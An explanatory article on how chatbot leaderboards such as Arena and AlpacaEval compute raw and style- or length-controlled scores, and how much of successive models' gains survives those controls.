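# How much of newer chatbots' gains survives control for style and length

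## How raw and style-controlled scores are computed

Companies release new versions of the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini several times a year. One common way to test whether a new model is better than the old one is to have people vote. In each comparison, called a battle, a person types a prompt, two models answer it side by side with their names hidden, and the person picks the better answer. The best-known site for battles is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website that turns the votes into a leaderboard. Researchers who cannot wait for human voters often have another language model, called an AI judge, pick the better answer. New models usually beat old ones with both human voters and AI judges. They also tend to write longer answers with more headings, bullet points and bold type, which voters tend to like too.

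Suppose a new model wins 64% of its battles against its predecessor and writes answers twice as long. The usual way to estimate how much of that lead would remain if both models wrote at the same length is to add length and formatting to the logistic regression that produces the scores, using votes that already exist. Collecting new votes on answers of matched length would be slow, and trimming an answer changes more than its length.

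### From battles to a score

Arena's scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. It gives every competitor a single number, its strength, and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two strengths:

P(A wins) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B)

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), converts any number x to a value between 0 and 1. Equal strengths give 0.5, and a large lead gives a value close to 1. Here x is the log-odds of a win, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. For a 64% win rate, that is ln(0.64 / 0.36), or about 0.58.

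In LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a blog post of August 2024, the researchers who ran the site at the time write the calculation out as a regression. Every battle is one row of data. The row has a column for each model on the leaderboard, holding 1 for the model on the left of the screen, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for everyone else. The outcome is 1 if the left answer wins. The regression then finds the strengths under which the recorded votes are most probable. (LMSYS also reweights the rows, because the site does not pair all models equally often.)

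These scores require a rule for counting ties. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits the same kind of regression to votes from its own arena and counts a tie, or a vote of "both are bad", as half a win for each side. A 64% win rate under this rule includes half the ties.

The statistical model estimates all strengths jointly, so the scores also compare chatbots that never faced each other in a battle. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the model predicts that A beats C 76% of the time. This assumes that strength can be measured on a single scale. A chatbot that does well against one rival and badly against another, for reasons specific to the pairing, still gets one score somewhere in between.

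The fitted strengths are small decimals, so Arena multiplies them by 400 and adds 1,000, which puts them in the range of chess ratings. Arena calls this a "purely cosmetic transformation". Under the formula that Huang and colleagues print, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A lead of 100 points therefore multiplies them by the fourth root of ten, which gives odds of about 1.78 to 1, or a 64% win rate.

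| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 25 | 53.6% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

Gaps between scores look bigger than they are. A 25-point lead can appear in a launch announcement, even though voters still prefer the other model nearly half the time. One unit of log-odds is about 174 points.

The formula uses only the differences between strengths, so adding 50 points to every model's score leaves every prediction the same. CRAN's *Bradley-Terry Models in R*, the guide to a statistics package for such models, likewise describes abilities as relative rather than absolute. A score of 1,450 is therefore meaningful only when compared with another score from the same fit.

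A score that rests on wins and losses alone, as all of the above do, is a raw score.

### Adding style to the regression

What LMSYS did in 2024 was to add a few columns. Next to the columns for the models, each row now also holds measures of how the two answers differ in presentation. There are four of these style features. One is length in tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. The others are the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages written in markdown, the light markup that a chat window turns into formatted text. The formula becomes

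P(A wins) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + style coefficients × standardised style differences)

and a single fit estimates the strengths and the style coefficients together. The strengths from this longer regression are the style-controlled scores. If two answers have identical length and formatting, the style term is zero and only the strengths are left. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, who applied the same regression to the verdicts of AI judges, phrase the question behind it as "What would the preference be if everyone has the same style?"

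The regression does not use the plain difference in tokens. For two answers with feature values a and b, it uses

(a − b) / (a + b)

LMSYS explains the choice of formula with two pairs of answers, each 20 tokens apart. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens are about equally long, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens are very different in length. The formula gives a difference of 0.02 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second.

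The formula depends only on the ratio of the two lengths. An answer twice as long as the other gives 0.33, three times as long gives 0.5, and ten times as long gives 0.82, and the value never exceeds 1. An answer of 4,000 tokens against one of 2,000 therefore counts the same as 40 against 20, though voters may not see those gaps as equal. The formula behaves more oddly for formatting. If one answer has no headers, the difference is 1 whether the other has one header or fifteen.

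Other groups' methods differ slightly. Li and colleagues measure formatting as the number of headers, lists and bold passages per token, while LMSYS uses plain counts. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark with its own regression, passes the plain difference in token counts through a curve that flattens as the difference grows.

Finally, LMSYS standardises each normalised difference by dividing it by its standard deviation, the typical spread over all battles, so that the coefficients for length and bold type are comparable. Each style coefficient is then the change in the log-odds of winning associated with a difference of one standard deviation in that feature. The post gives the coefficients for three versions of the regression. The points column shows them converted at 174 points per unit of log-odds.

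| Style feature | Coefficient, all four controlled | In points | Coefficient, formatting only | Coefficient, length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.249 | 43 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 4 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 3 | 0.056 | – |

Length has the largest effect of the style features. Between two models of equal strength, an answer longer by one standard deviation would win about 56% of the time, and the three formatting features together have less than a third as much effect. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists more than tripled. Long answers usually contain more lists, so the list feature partly stood in for length. The size of a style coefficient therefore depends on which other features are in the regression, and the coefficient for lists is not a clean measure of how much voters like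 them.

The length coefficient also depends on the voters and their questions. Huang and colleagues ran two rounds of voting a few days apart and estimated a coefficient of 0.17 in the first and 0.39 in the second. Both samples were small and had wide margins of error, and the first round's margin includes zero. Still, 0.249 is an estimate from one set of votes in 2024 and should not be applied to votes that differ much from those.

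A regression can separate length from strength, even when the new model usually writes more than the old one, because their relative lengths vary from prompt to prompt. The new model may write three times as much as its rival in some battles and slightly less in others. If it wins more often in the battles where it writes much more, the regression attributes that difference to length. If these were the only two models and the new one wrote exactly twice as much in every battle, the regression could not separate the two effects. Most of the information about the length coefficient comes from this variation within pairs of models, since each model already has its own strength term to account for its general level of performance.

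The regression applies the same length coefficient to every model on the leaderboard, so it adjusts for 300 extra tokens of careful derivation just as it does for 300 extra tokens of padding.

### How much control takes off a lead

The effect on a lead follows from the formula. In any one battle between a new model and its predecessor, the log-odds of a win for the new model are the controlled gap between them plus the style coefficient times the style difference in that battle. The raw regression has no style columns, so it must describe all these battles with a single gap, and the best single gap lies close to their average. Rearranged, that gives

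controlled gap ≈ raw gap − style coefficient × average style difference

with the style difference in standard deviations, and one such product for each feature under control.

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the length coefficient of 0.249. A new model wins 64% of battles against an old one, a raw lead of 100 points. Its answers average 600 tokens and the old model's average 300, so the normalised length difference is 300 / 900, or 0.33. LMSYS's post gives no standard deviations, so this example assumes one of 0.3, which makes the difference 0.33 / 0.3, or about 1.11 standard deviations. Multiplying that by 0.249 gives 0.277 in log-odds, or about 48 points. Subtracting this length effect leaves about 52 points of the 100-point lead, and the expected win rate at equal length falls from 64% to about 57%.

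So roughly half of this lead would survive, but that figure depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the control would remove 72 points and leave 28. With 0.4, it would remove 36 and leave 64. With the standard deviation back at 0.3, using the two length coefficients from Huang and colleagues leaves 67 or 24 points. The same two models, with the same win rate and answer lengths, can thus have quite different controlled leads depending on the other battles in the data.

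One reason the rule is approximate is that the sigmoid is curved, so its average over many battles differs from its value at the average length difference. The error is small at ordinary gaps. For example, suppose the two answers were equally long in half the battles and the normalised difference was 0.67 in the other half, so that the average is still 0.33. A controlled lead of 52 points would then produce a raw lead of 98, while the rule predicts 100.

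The other reason is that each model's score on a real leaderboard rests on battles with dozens of opponents, and normalised differences do not add up from one pair to the next. If A writes twice as much as B, and B twice as much as C, the difference is 0.33 for each pair, but A against C is 0.6, not 0.67. An outsider with average lengths and a published coefficient can estimate how much the control removed, but needs the votes and a refit to get the exact controlled score.

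An experiment by Li and colleagues shows the effect of this subtraction when only a model's instructions change. They told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to explain things in as much detail as possible, and its average answer grew from 606 to 834 tokens. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers against those of an older GPT-4. The raw win rate rose from 44.5% to 53.5%, while the style-controlled win rate fell from 41.7% to 39.8%.

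Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can game the controlled score by manipulating length or markdown, which seems right for tricks this simple. But the same table also shows the control overcorrecting. When they told the model to use as much markdown as possible, its raw score barely moved, from 44.5 to 44.9, while its controlled score dropped from 41.7 to 34.9. The extra formatting had gained the model almost nothing with the judge, but the regression still subtracted about seven points because it applies one formatting effect, estimated across all the models in the fit. That single estimate will correct too little for some models and too much for others.

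### Gains, and the share that survives

A successor pair is a model together with the later model that replaced it, or two versions of the same model. The gain is the successor's score minus its predecessor's. Each pair has a raw gain and a style-controlled gain, and dividing the second by the first gives the surviving share:

surviving share = style-controlled gain / raw gain

In the invented example, the surviving share is 52 / 100, or 52%. The share can exceed 100%. If the successor had won the same 64% of battles with answers half as long as its predecessor's, the style difference would have the opposite sign, and control would raise the lead from 100 points to about 148.

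Both scores in a subtraction must come from the same fit, because each fit's zero point is arbitrary and cancels only when both scores share it. Raw and controlled scores come from different fits. Huang and colleagues set the average model in their arena to 1,000 in both, so a model that drops 60 points under control has lost 60 points relative to the field. That drop doesn't show how its lead over a particular predecessor changed. A successor's gain over its predecessor must therefore be calculated within each fit before the raw and controlled gains are compared.

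Dates matter for the same reason, and Arena keeps changing what goes into the fit. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that on 12 May 2026 the site began to count votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary one-model chats. The prompts in these battles are longer and harder than the rest. The votes also showed two new biases, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation, so Arena added a term to the regression for each. Arena planned to add votes from the preceding March to May over the next month and warned that scores might shift slightly. It had already changed its vote filters in September 2025 and again in January 2026. In August 2025 it returned the leaderboard for models with web search to the plain Bradley–Terry model, because it had noticed that style works differently there.

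According to Huang and colleagues, Arena's leaderboard has shown style-controlled scores by default since May 2025. A score copied from the front page in early 2024 is therefore raw and one copied in 2026 is controlled, so the difference between them is meaningless.

Comparing scores from the same date avoids this problem. Arena has released its leaderboard history as a public dataset with dated entries, including scores with and without style control for text, vision, search and document tasks. If a model and its successor were on the leaderboard together, anyone can take the raw and style-controlled scores of both from one day and compute both gains. According to the dataset's announcement, the average score of the top five text models rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. That difference of almost 500 points would mean that the later leaders beat the earlier ones about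 95% of the time, but only if the scale's zero point stayed fixed through every refit in between.

Two models that never shared a leaderboard can be compared through a third model that appeared on both. Huang and colleagues did this for their two rounds of voting, which had only one model in common, an assistant released by NVIDIA. They measured each model's lead or deficit against that assistant within a round, then compared these gaps across rounds. This removes the effect of each round's zero point, but not of any differences between the rounds' questions and voters.

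Changes in rank are a poor measure of gains because they depend on how close other models' scores are. Where scores are tightly grouped, losing a few points can drop a model five places, while a model with a large lead at the top might lose 40 points and keep its rank. Arena also lets models share a rank. When LMSYS first introduced style control, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th, but one cannot tell from that alone whether it lost 10 points or 50.

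The surviving share has its own weakness: it divides by the raw gain, so it is misleading when that gain is small or negative. If control removes 15 points, the surviving share is 85% for a raw gain of 100 points, −50% for a raw gain of 10, and −200% for a raw gain of 5. If the successor lost by 5 points on the raw scores and by 20 after control, the surviving share is 400%, even though the successor did worse on both measures. In such cases, it is better to report the two gains in points rather than their ratio.

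Sampling error makes this worse. Huang and colleagues estimate the error by resampling their battles at random 1,000 times and refitting each time, and the 95% margins on a single model are often 40 points or more either way. Arena has far more votes and much narrower margins, but the problem remains. If a raw gain is 20 points with a margin of 7, and the control removes 10 points, the share that survives is 23% at the lower end of the margin and 63% at the upper end.

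Even a well-measured share doesn't show whether the control removed the effect of a confounder or a mediator. A confounder raises the score without being part of quality, as when voters pick the longer of two equally good answers because it looks more thorough. A mediator is a route through which real quality raises the score, as when a model's answer is longer because it explains a step its rival skipped. In the invented example above, the regression would subtract the same 48 points in either case. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. It gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the chain of thought can make an answer both longer and better.

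## GPT-4 and its successors on AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark that a Stanford University research group released in 2023. Its leaderboard ends in December 2024, but it is still a useful first case because every model answered the same questions and was compared with the same baseline model, and the project published each model's win rate with and without control for length.

The benchmark consists of 805 instructions, most of them simple and all in English. For each instruction, an AI judge compares a new model's answer with a stored answer from a reference model. Since version 2.0, released in January 2024, the November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo has been both the reference model and the judge. The judge gives a probability that the new answer is better, and the raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, expressed as a percentage. The reference model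 scores 50% by definition.

According to Tatsu Lab's *alpaca eval*, the Stanford group's documentation for its software, the GPT-4 judge in version 1 chose the longer answer 68% of the time and answers with lists 69% of the time. The group's human annotators did so 64% and 61% of the time. A table in Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's guide to the benchmark, shows that a rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the majority of human annotators 62.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single human annotator and 69.2% for the GPT-4 judge.

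Models were also writing longer answers. *Reflection-Tuning* (2023) includes a copy of the version 1 leaderboard, in which the average answer grows from 307 characters for OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 to 827 for ChatGPT and 1,365 for GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2,049.

### The length-control regression

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference model's. Like Arena, they fit a logistic regression, but theirs has three terms:

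log-odds of a win = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

The first term represents the model's identity. θ_m is the strength of the model under test and θ_b is the strength of the reference, so the term plays the same role as the difference in strength between two models in the Bradley–Terry model.

The second term accounts for length using tanh, an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1. A length difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76, two give 0.96 and three give 0.995, so once an answer is much longer than the reference, adding more text barely changes the term. The coefficient φ sets how much length matters and is different for each model, whereas Arena uses one length coefficient for all models. If extra paragraphs make the judge more likely to prefer one model's answers but have no effect for another's, the two models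 can get different corrections.

In the third term, γ_x measures how hard instruction x is for the reference model, and the ψ values determine how strongly a model's results depend on that difficulty. For example, if GPT-4 Turbo were much better at coding than at other tasks, any opponent would tend to do worse on the coding instructions. Difficulty is unrelated to style, but Dubois and colleagues include it because it explains some of the variation in the verdicts, which makes the other estimates more precise.

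"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" estimates the difficulty of each of the 805 instructions once, using all models together, and then fits the remaining parameters separately for each model. Adding a new model to the leaderboard therefore doesn't change the existing scores.

The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability of a win across instructions, with the length term set to zero and the other two terms kept. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote answers averaging 1,140 characters, a little over half the reference's length. Its raw win rate was 15.8% and its length-controlled win rate was 30.2%. In log-odds, the change is from −1.67 to −0.84, so by this estimate about half of its deficit against GPT-4 Turbo came from writing less. The estimate requires some extrapolation, since a model with such short answers probably matched the reference's length on relatively few instructions.

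Giving each model its own length coefficient also makes it possible to inflate the controlled win rate. Someone could cut most of a model's answers to a few characters and leave intact only the good ones that are about as long as the reference's. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the controlled rate was 25.9%. They added a mild penalty on large values of the length coefficient, which lowered the controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

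### Telling one model to write less or more

Dubois and colleagues also tested their control by changing only a model's instructions, as Li and colleagues did with Llama. They ran six models three times each: with no extra instruction, with a request to be as concise as possible while still giving all necessary information, and with a request for as much detail as possible. The figures below are win rates in per cent for four of the models, including Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral.

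| Model | Concise, raw | Concise, controlled | Standard, raw | Standard, controlled | Verbose, raw | Verbose, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |

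Without length control, changing one sentence in the prompt can move GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 41 percentage points. The verbose version wins 64% of the time against the standard one, and a company could have released it as a new model and reported that win rate as an improvement. With length control, the verbose version gains only 1.6 points over the standard one, and the 41-point range shrinks to about 10.

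The control does less for Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 than for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 2.1's range shrinks only from 15.2 points to 12.1, and GPT-4's from 13.8 to 12.2. (In log-odds the reduction is larger, at around 40% for both.) Asking Claude 2.1 for more detail still raises its score by 5 points after control. Some of that gain may be deserved, since the extra detail can be useful. Even so, a gain of a few points after control may come only from a change in how much a model tends to write.

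*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found the same weakness with a different method. It tested a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B trained to obey word limits. The model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%, depending on the limit.

### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

Dubois and colleagues' main evidence for their correction is that it brings AlpacaEval's rankings closer to Chatbot Arena's. Across 38 models on both leaderboards, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and 1 means that the order is identical. The evidence of improvement is only suggestive, because their test gave a p-value of 0.07.

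Part of the change comes from open models with long answers falling in the rankings. Snorkel's fine-tuned Mistral model averaged 2,616 characters per answer and had a raw win rate of 34.9%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%. After controlling for length, Snorkel's win rate fell to 30.0% and Claude 3 Opus's rose to 40.4%. Dubois and colleagues say this pattern fits the hypothesis that open models had exploited the judge's preference for longer answers.

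A correlation of 0.98 means that the AI judge and Arena's voters rank the models in nearly the same order, but both could still be wrong about which answers are correct. A voter can easily prefer a confident wrong answer, and Dubois and colleagues call Arena only a "silver standard" because its users may pay attention to surface features rather than facts. Arena also had no style control at the time, so the correction moved AlpacaEval towards a ranking in which length still counted.

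The correlation also depends on the models compared. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) repeated the comparison for 20 of Arena's top models and got 0.908 for length-controlled AlpacaEval. LMSYS had an interest in the result because it was introducing a rival benchmark, Arena-Hard, which scored 0.941 on the same test. Still, one would expect a lower correlation here, because it is easy to rank GPT-4 above a small open model from early 2023 and much harder to order 20 strong models correctly.

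### The gains from model to model

The figures below come mainly from a copy of the official leaderboard dated 22 May 2024, in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (2024). The figures for Claude 2 are from Dubois and colleagues, and those for Llama 2 are from Klu. Every model was compared with the same reference, so win rates in the same column can be subtracted from one another. Win rates are in per cent and gains in percentage points.

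| Successor pair | Raw win rates | Raw gain | Controlled win rates | Controlled gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) → GPT-4 (June 2023) | 22.1 → 15.8 | −6.3 | 35.3 → 30.2 | −5.1 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) → GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023) | 15.8 → 50.0 | +34.2 | 30.2 → 50.0 | +19.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023) → GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 50.0 → 46.1 | −3.9 | 50.0 → 55.0 | +5.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) → GPT-4o (May 2024) | 46.1 → 51.3 | +5.2 | 55.0 → 57.5 | +2.5 |
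| Claude 2 → Claude 3 Opus | 17.2 → 29.1 | +11.9 | 28.2 → 40.5 | +12.3 |
| Llama 2 70B → Llama 3 70B | 13.9 → 33.2 | +19.3 | 14.7 → 34.4 | +19.7 |

The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo is the largest before length control and shrinks the most after it. Average response length rose by 80% between the two models, and 58% of the gain, almost 20 points, remains after control. That is twice GPT-4 Turbo's range in the prompting test.

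GPT-4 Turbo was judging its own answers here, so self-preference may affect the size of this gain, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Dubois and colleagues repeated the evaluation with two other judges. The gap between the two models was 15.7 points with Mistral Large as judge and 29.5 with Claude 3 Opus, which has no obvious source of bias towards an OpenAI model.

The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo has a lower raw win rate than the November 2023 version, but its win rate is 5 points higher after controlling for length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* lists average lengths of 277 words for the April version and 324 for the November one. The April version's shorter answers lost it wins with the judge, and controlling for length restores them. The share of the gain that survives control is not meaningful for this pair, because the raw gain is negative.

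GPT-4o wrote about as much as its predecessor, the April version (282 words against 277), yet controlling for length halves its gain, to 2.5 points. This is because AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model, which raised the April version's win rate by 8.9 points and GPT-4o's by only 6.2. The comparison is weak evidence either way. With 805 instructions, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is up to 1.8 points, so the controlled gain could easily be noise.

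For Claude and Llama, the gain grows slightly under control. Llama 2 averaged 296 words and Llama 3 averaged 302, both close to the reference's 324, so there was little length difference to correct for. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* swaps Llama 2's raw and controlled win rates relative to Klu, but the gain still grows, from 18.5 points raw to 20.5 controlled. Claude's result is harder to explain, because Claude 3 Opus wrote about 30% more than Claude 2, and controlling for length should have reduced its gain.

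### Why win rates near 0% and 100% are hard to compare

The percentage scale explains the result for Claude. The sigmoid that converts a gap in strength into a win rate is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so the same 0.5 gain in log-odds against the reference adds 12 points to a win rate that starts at 50%, 8 points to one that starts at 15.8%, and only 3 points to one that starts at 5%.

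Controlling for length raised Claude 2's win rate from 17% to 28% and Claude 3 Opus's from 29% to 41%. Both moved closer to 50%, where the same difference in strength produces a larger gap in win rate. Converting the win rates to log-odds removes most of this distortion. The conversion is approximate because each win rate is an average over instructions of different difficulty.

| Successor pair | Surviving share, percentage points | Raw gain, log-odds | Controlled gain, log-odds | Surviving share, log-odds |
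|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) → GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023) | 58% | 1.67 | 0.84 | 50% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) → GPT-4o | 48% | 0.21 | 0.10 | 49% |
| Claude 2 → Claude 3 Opus | 103% | 0.68 | 0.55 | 81% |
| Llama 2 70B → Llama 3 70B | 102% | 1.12 | 1.11 | 99% |

On this scale, Claude's gain shrinks by about a fifth, as expected of a successor that writes more. Llama's gain barely changes with Klu's figures and grows by 11% with the other order.

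Version 1 of AlpacaEval had the same problem at the top of the scale because almost every good chatbot could beat its reference, text-davinci-003. The leaderboard in *Reflection-Tuning* lists win rates of 89.4% for ChatGPT, 91.4% for Claude 2 and 95.3% for GPT-4. The 6-point gap between ChatGPT and GPT-4 is 0.88 in log-odds, which would be more than 21 points if the two win rates were equally far above and below 50%. Sampling error also shrinks near 0% and 100%, but more slowly than the differences between models, so the models become harder to tell apart.

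Switching the reference model to GPT-4 Turbo left more room to distinguish strong models but pushed weaker models' win rates closer together. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) left its AlpacaEval 2.0 results out of the main text because its models' win rates against GPT-4 Turbo were too close to show meaningful differences.

### The benchmark since 2024

According to Klu, the official leaderboard last changed on 27 December 2024 and includes no frontier model from 2025 or 2026. Its highest length-controlled win rate, 86.5%, belongs to NullModel, an adversarial entry that its creators built to show that the benchmark can be gamed. A fine-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, is among the ordinary entries near the top, with 76.7%. GPT-4o had 57.5% against the same reference. Few people would conclude that the small model was the better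 assistant, and length can't explain its score, since its raw win rate was almost the same, at 77.8%.

Researchers who study training methods kept using AlpacaEval anyway. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) calls it "a leading benchmark" for instruction following and alignment with human preference, and *SP^2DPO* (2026) reports both raw and length-controlled win rates. Tatsu Lab warns in its documentation that AlpacaEval does not test for harmful behaviour and that its judges give more weight to style than to factual accuracy.

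OpenAI's standard service no longer offers the judge needed for new results on the original scale. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records that the company shut down that model, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, on 26 March 2026. The project stored the reference answers, so they still exist. Klu notes that the project added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025, although its scores are not comparable with the published ones. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 as well, on 14 January 2027.

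## Successive releases on Chatbot Arena, 2024 to 2026

Arena, first called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena, has collected votes from people since 2023, so it does not depend on a judge model that a company can switch off. In late November 2026, Arena (2026) counted 9.2 million votes on 427 text models, the largest public record of its kind. Visitors ask whatever they like, so a gain on Arena reflects ordinary use better than a gain on AlpacaEval's 805 fixed instructions. However, the questions, the voters and the website all change over time, and any of these changes can move a model's score.

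### The first controlled ranking

LMSYS introduced style control in August 2024 to examine why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, did so well, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than anecdotal experience suggested they should. Style partly explained both results.

The effect of controlling for length and formatting is easiest to see in five models that tied for sixth place on raw votes. With the controls, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked 4th, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 6th, an experimental Gemini 1.5 Flash 9th, GPT-4o mini 11th and xAI's Grok-2 mini 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS also lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but this overstates its overall change, since it ranked 6th both before and after. It did separate from GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, and it rose from 4th to 3rd on hard prompts.

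LMSYS's table ranks 20 models but gives no scores. It omits GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that GPT-4o mini replaced, so GPT-4o mini's fall to 11th shows how it compared with its rivals but not how much of its gain over GPT-3.5 Turbo survived. LMSYS's table does include several other successor pairs, and the table below lists their ranks, with the older model first.

| Successor pair | All prompts, raw | All prompts, controlled | Hard prompts, raw | Hard prompts, controlled |
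|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus → Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 → 6 | 10 → 4 | 14 → 2 | 7 → 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023) → GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 16 → 11 | 11 → 9 | 11 → 9 | 7 → 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) → GPT-4o (May 2024) | 11 → 5 | 9 → 2 | 9 → 2 | 7 → 3 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) → GPT-4o (August 2024) | 5 → 7 | 2 → 6 | 2 → 4 | 3 → 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) → Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 11 → 10 | 18 → 10 | – | 7 (May only) |

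Controlling for style and length shrinks Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over Claude 3 Opus from ten places to six. Sonnet is still well ahead, but the change in rank does not mean that 60% of its gain survived.

The April and May versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro were one place apart on raw votes. Controlling for length and formatting dropped the April version to 18th and left the May version at 10th. The newer model had apparently held its position with less help from them, so its improvement showed only after LMSYS applied the control. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo had a similar result on AlpacaEval, where it lost to the November version on raw verdicts and beat it after control.

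However, that April version already ranked above the November one in Arena's raw votes. AlpacaEval's judge was the November version itself, which may have favoured its own answers. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o ranks below the May version in every column, so length and formatting do not explain why voters liked it less.

LMSYS called length the dominant style factor and the effects of markdown secondary. The coefficients fit that description, but many models moved further in the rankings when LMSYS controlled only for formatting than when it controlled only for length. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th under length control and to 8th under formatting control. GPT-4o mini fell to 8th under length control and to 11th under formatting control.

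This is probably because the correction also depends on how much a model's style differs from its opponents' on average. A model that seldom uses headings or bold type differs from its opponents in most battles, but one that is only slightly terse will still write the longer answer quite often. When the regression omits length, formatting also acts as a partial proxy for it, which would explain why Claude 3 Opus ranked 8th when only formatting was controlled but 10th when both were.

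### Emoji and tone

In the April 2025 post *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the site's researchers Chen, Chiang and colleagues also observed that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than their predecessors, and asked whether this was helping them win.

Chen and colleagues counted the emojis in each answer and had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast Google model, rate the tone of the chatbot's side of each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. They told Gemini to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject, so a calm answer about a war should count as neutral. They then added emoji count and tone to the regression alongside length and formatting. The points below use the same conversion as before, 174 points per unit of log-odds.

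| Feature | Coefficient, all features controlled | In points | Coefficient, emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.238 | 41 | – |
| Headers | 0.029 | 5 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | 3 | – |
| Bold passages | 0.014 | 2 | – |
| Emoji | −0.004 | −1 | −0.005 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 5 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 3 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −4 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −7 | −0.052 |
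| Very negative tone | −0.003 | −1 | 0.001 |

Length still affects votes far more than anything else. Voters prefer a warm tone to a neutral one, but once the regression includes tone, emojis don't help a model and may slightly hurt it. When Chen and colleagues left length and formatting out of the regression, the penalty for a neutral tone nearly doubled, evidently because warm answers also tend to be longer and more heavily formatted.

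Controlling for all of these features lowered the rankings of Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, whose high placing was disputed that same month. It raised the ranking of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a plainer style.

Chen and colleagues also published plain win rates by tone, which make tone look much more powerful than the regression does. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 98 points. If switching from neutral to very positive moves both tone features by two or three standard deviations, the regression coefficients would give the very positive answer an advantage of only about 20 to 30 points. Most of the remaining gap presumably comes from the models themselves, since the expressive models in early 2025 were also newer and stronger, and wrote more.

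On these assumptions, controlling for tone could reduce a successor's gain by at most about 20 to 30 points. A reduction that large would require the old model to be always neutral and the new one always gushing, and real successors change less in tone than that.

Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time, which does not fit the idea that voters just like friendliness. Chen and colleagues suspect that in these conversations users asked for harsh answers, with prompts such as "Roast me". If so, the harsh tone was part of a good answer, and a regression that treats it purely as style would make the wrong correction.

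### The change of default and the data of July 2025

In May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues, the site made the style-controlled ranking its default view. Long answers could previously help a model take first place on the main leaderboard, and the change reduced that advantage. Sentiment control does not seem to have become part of the standard correction, since the site's July 2025 data release included token and markdown counts for style control but no tone labels.

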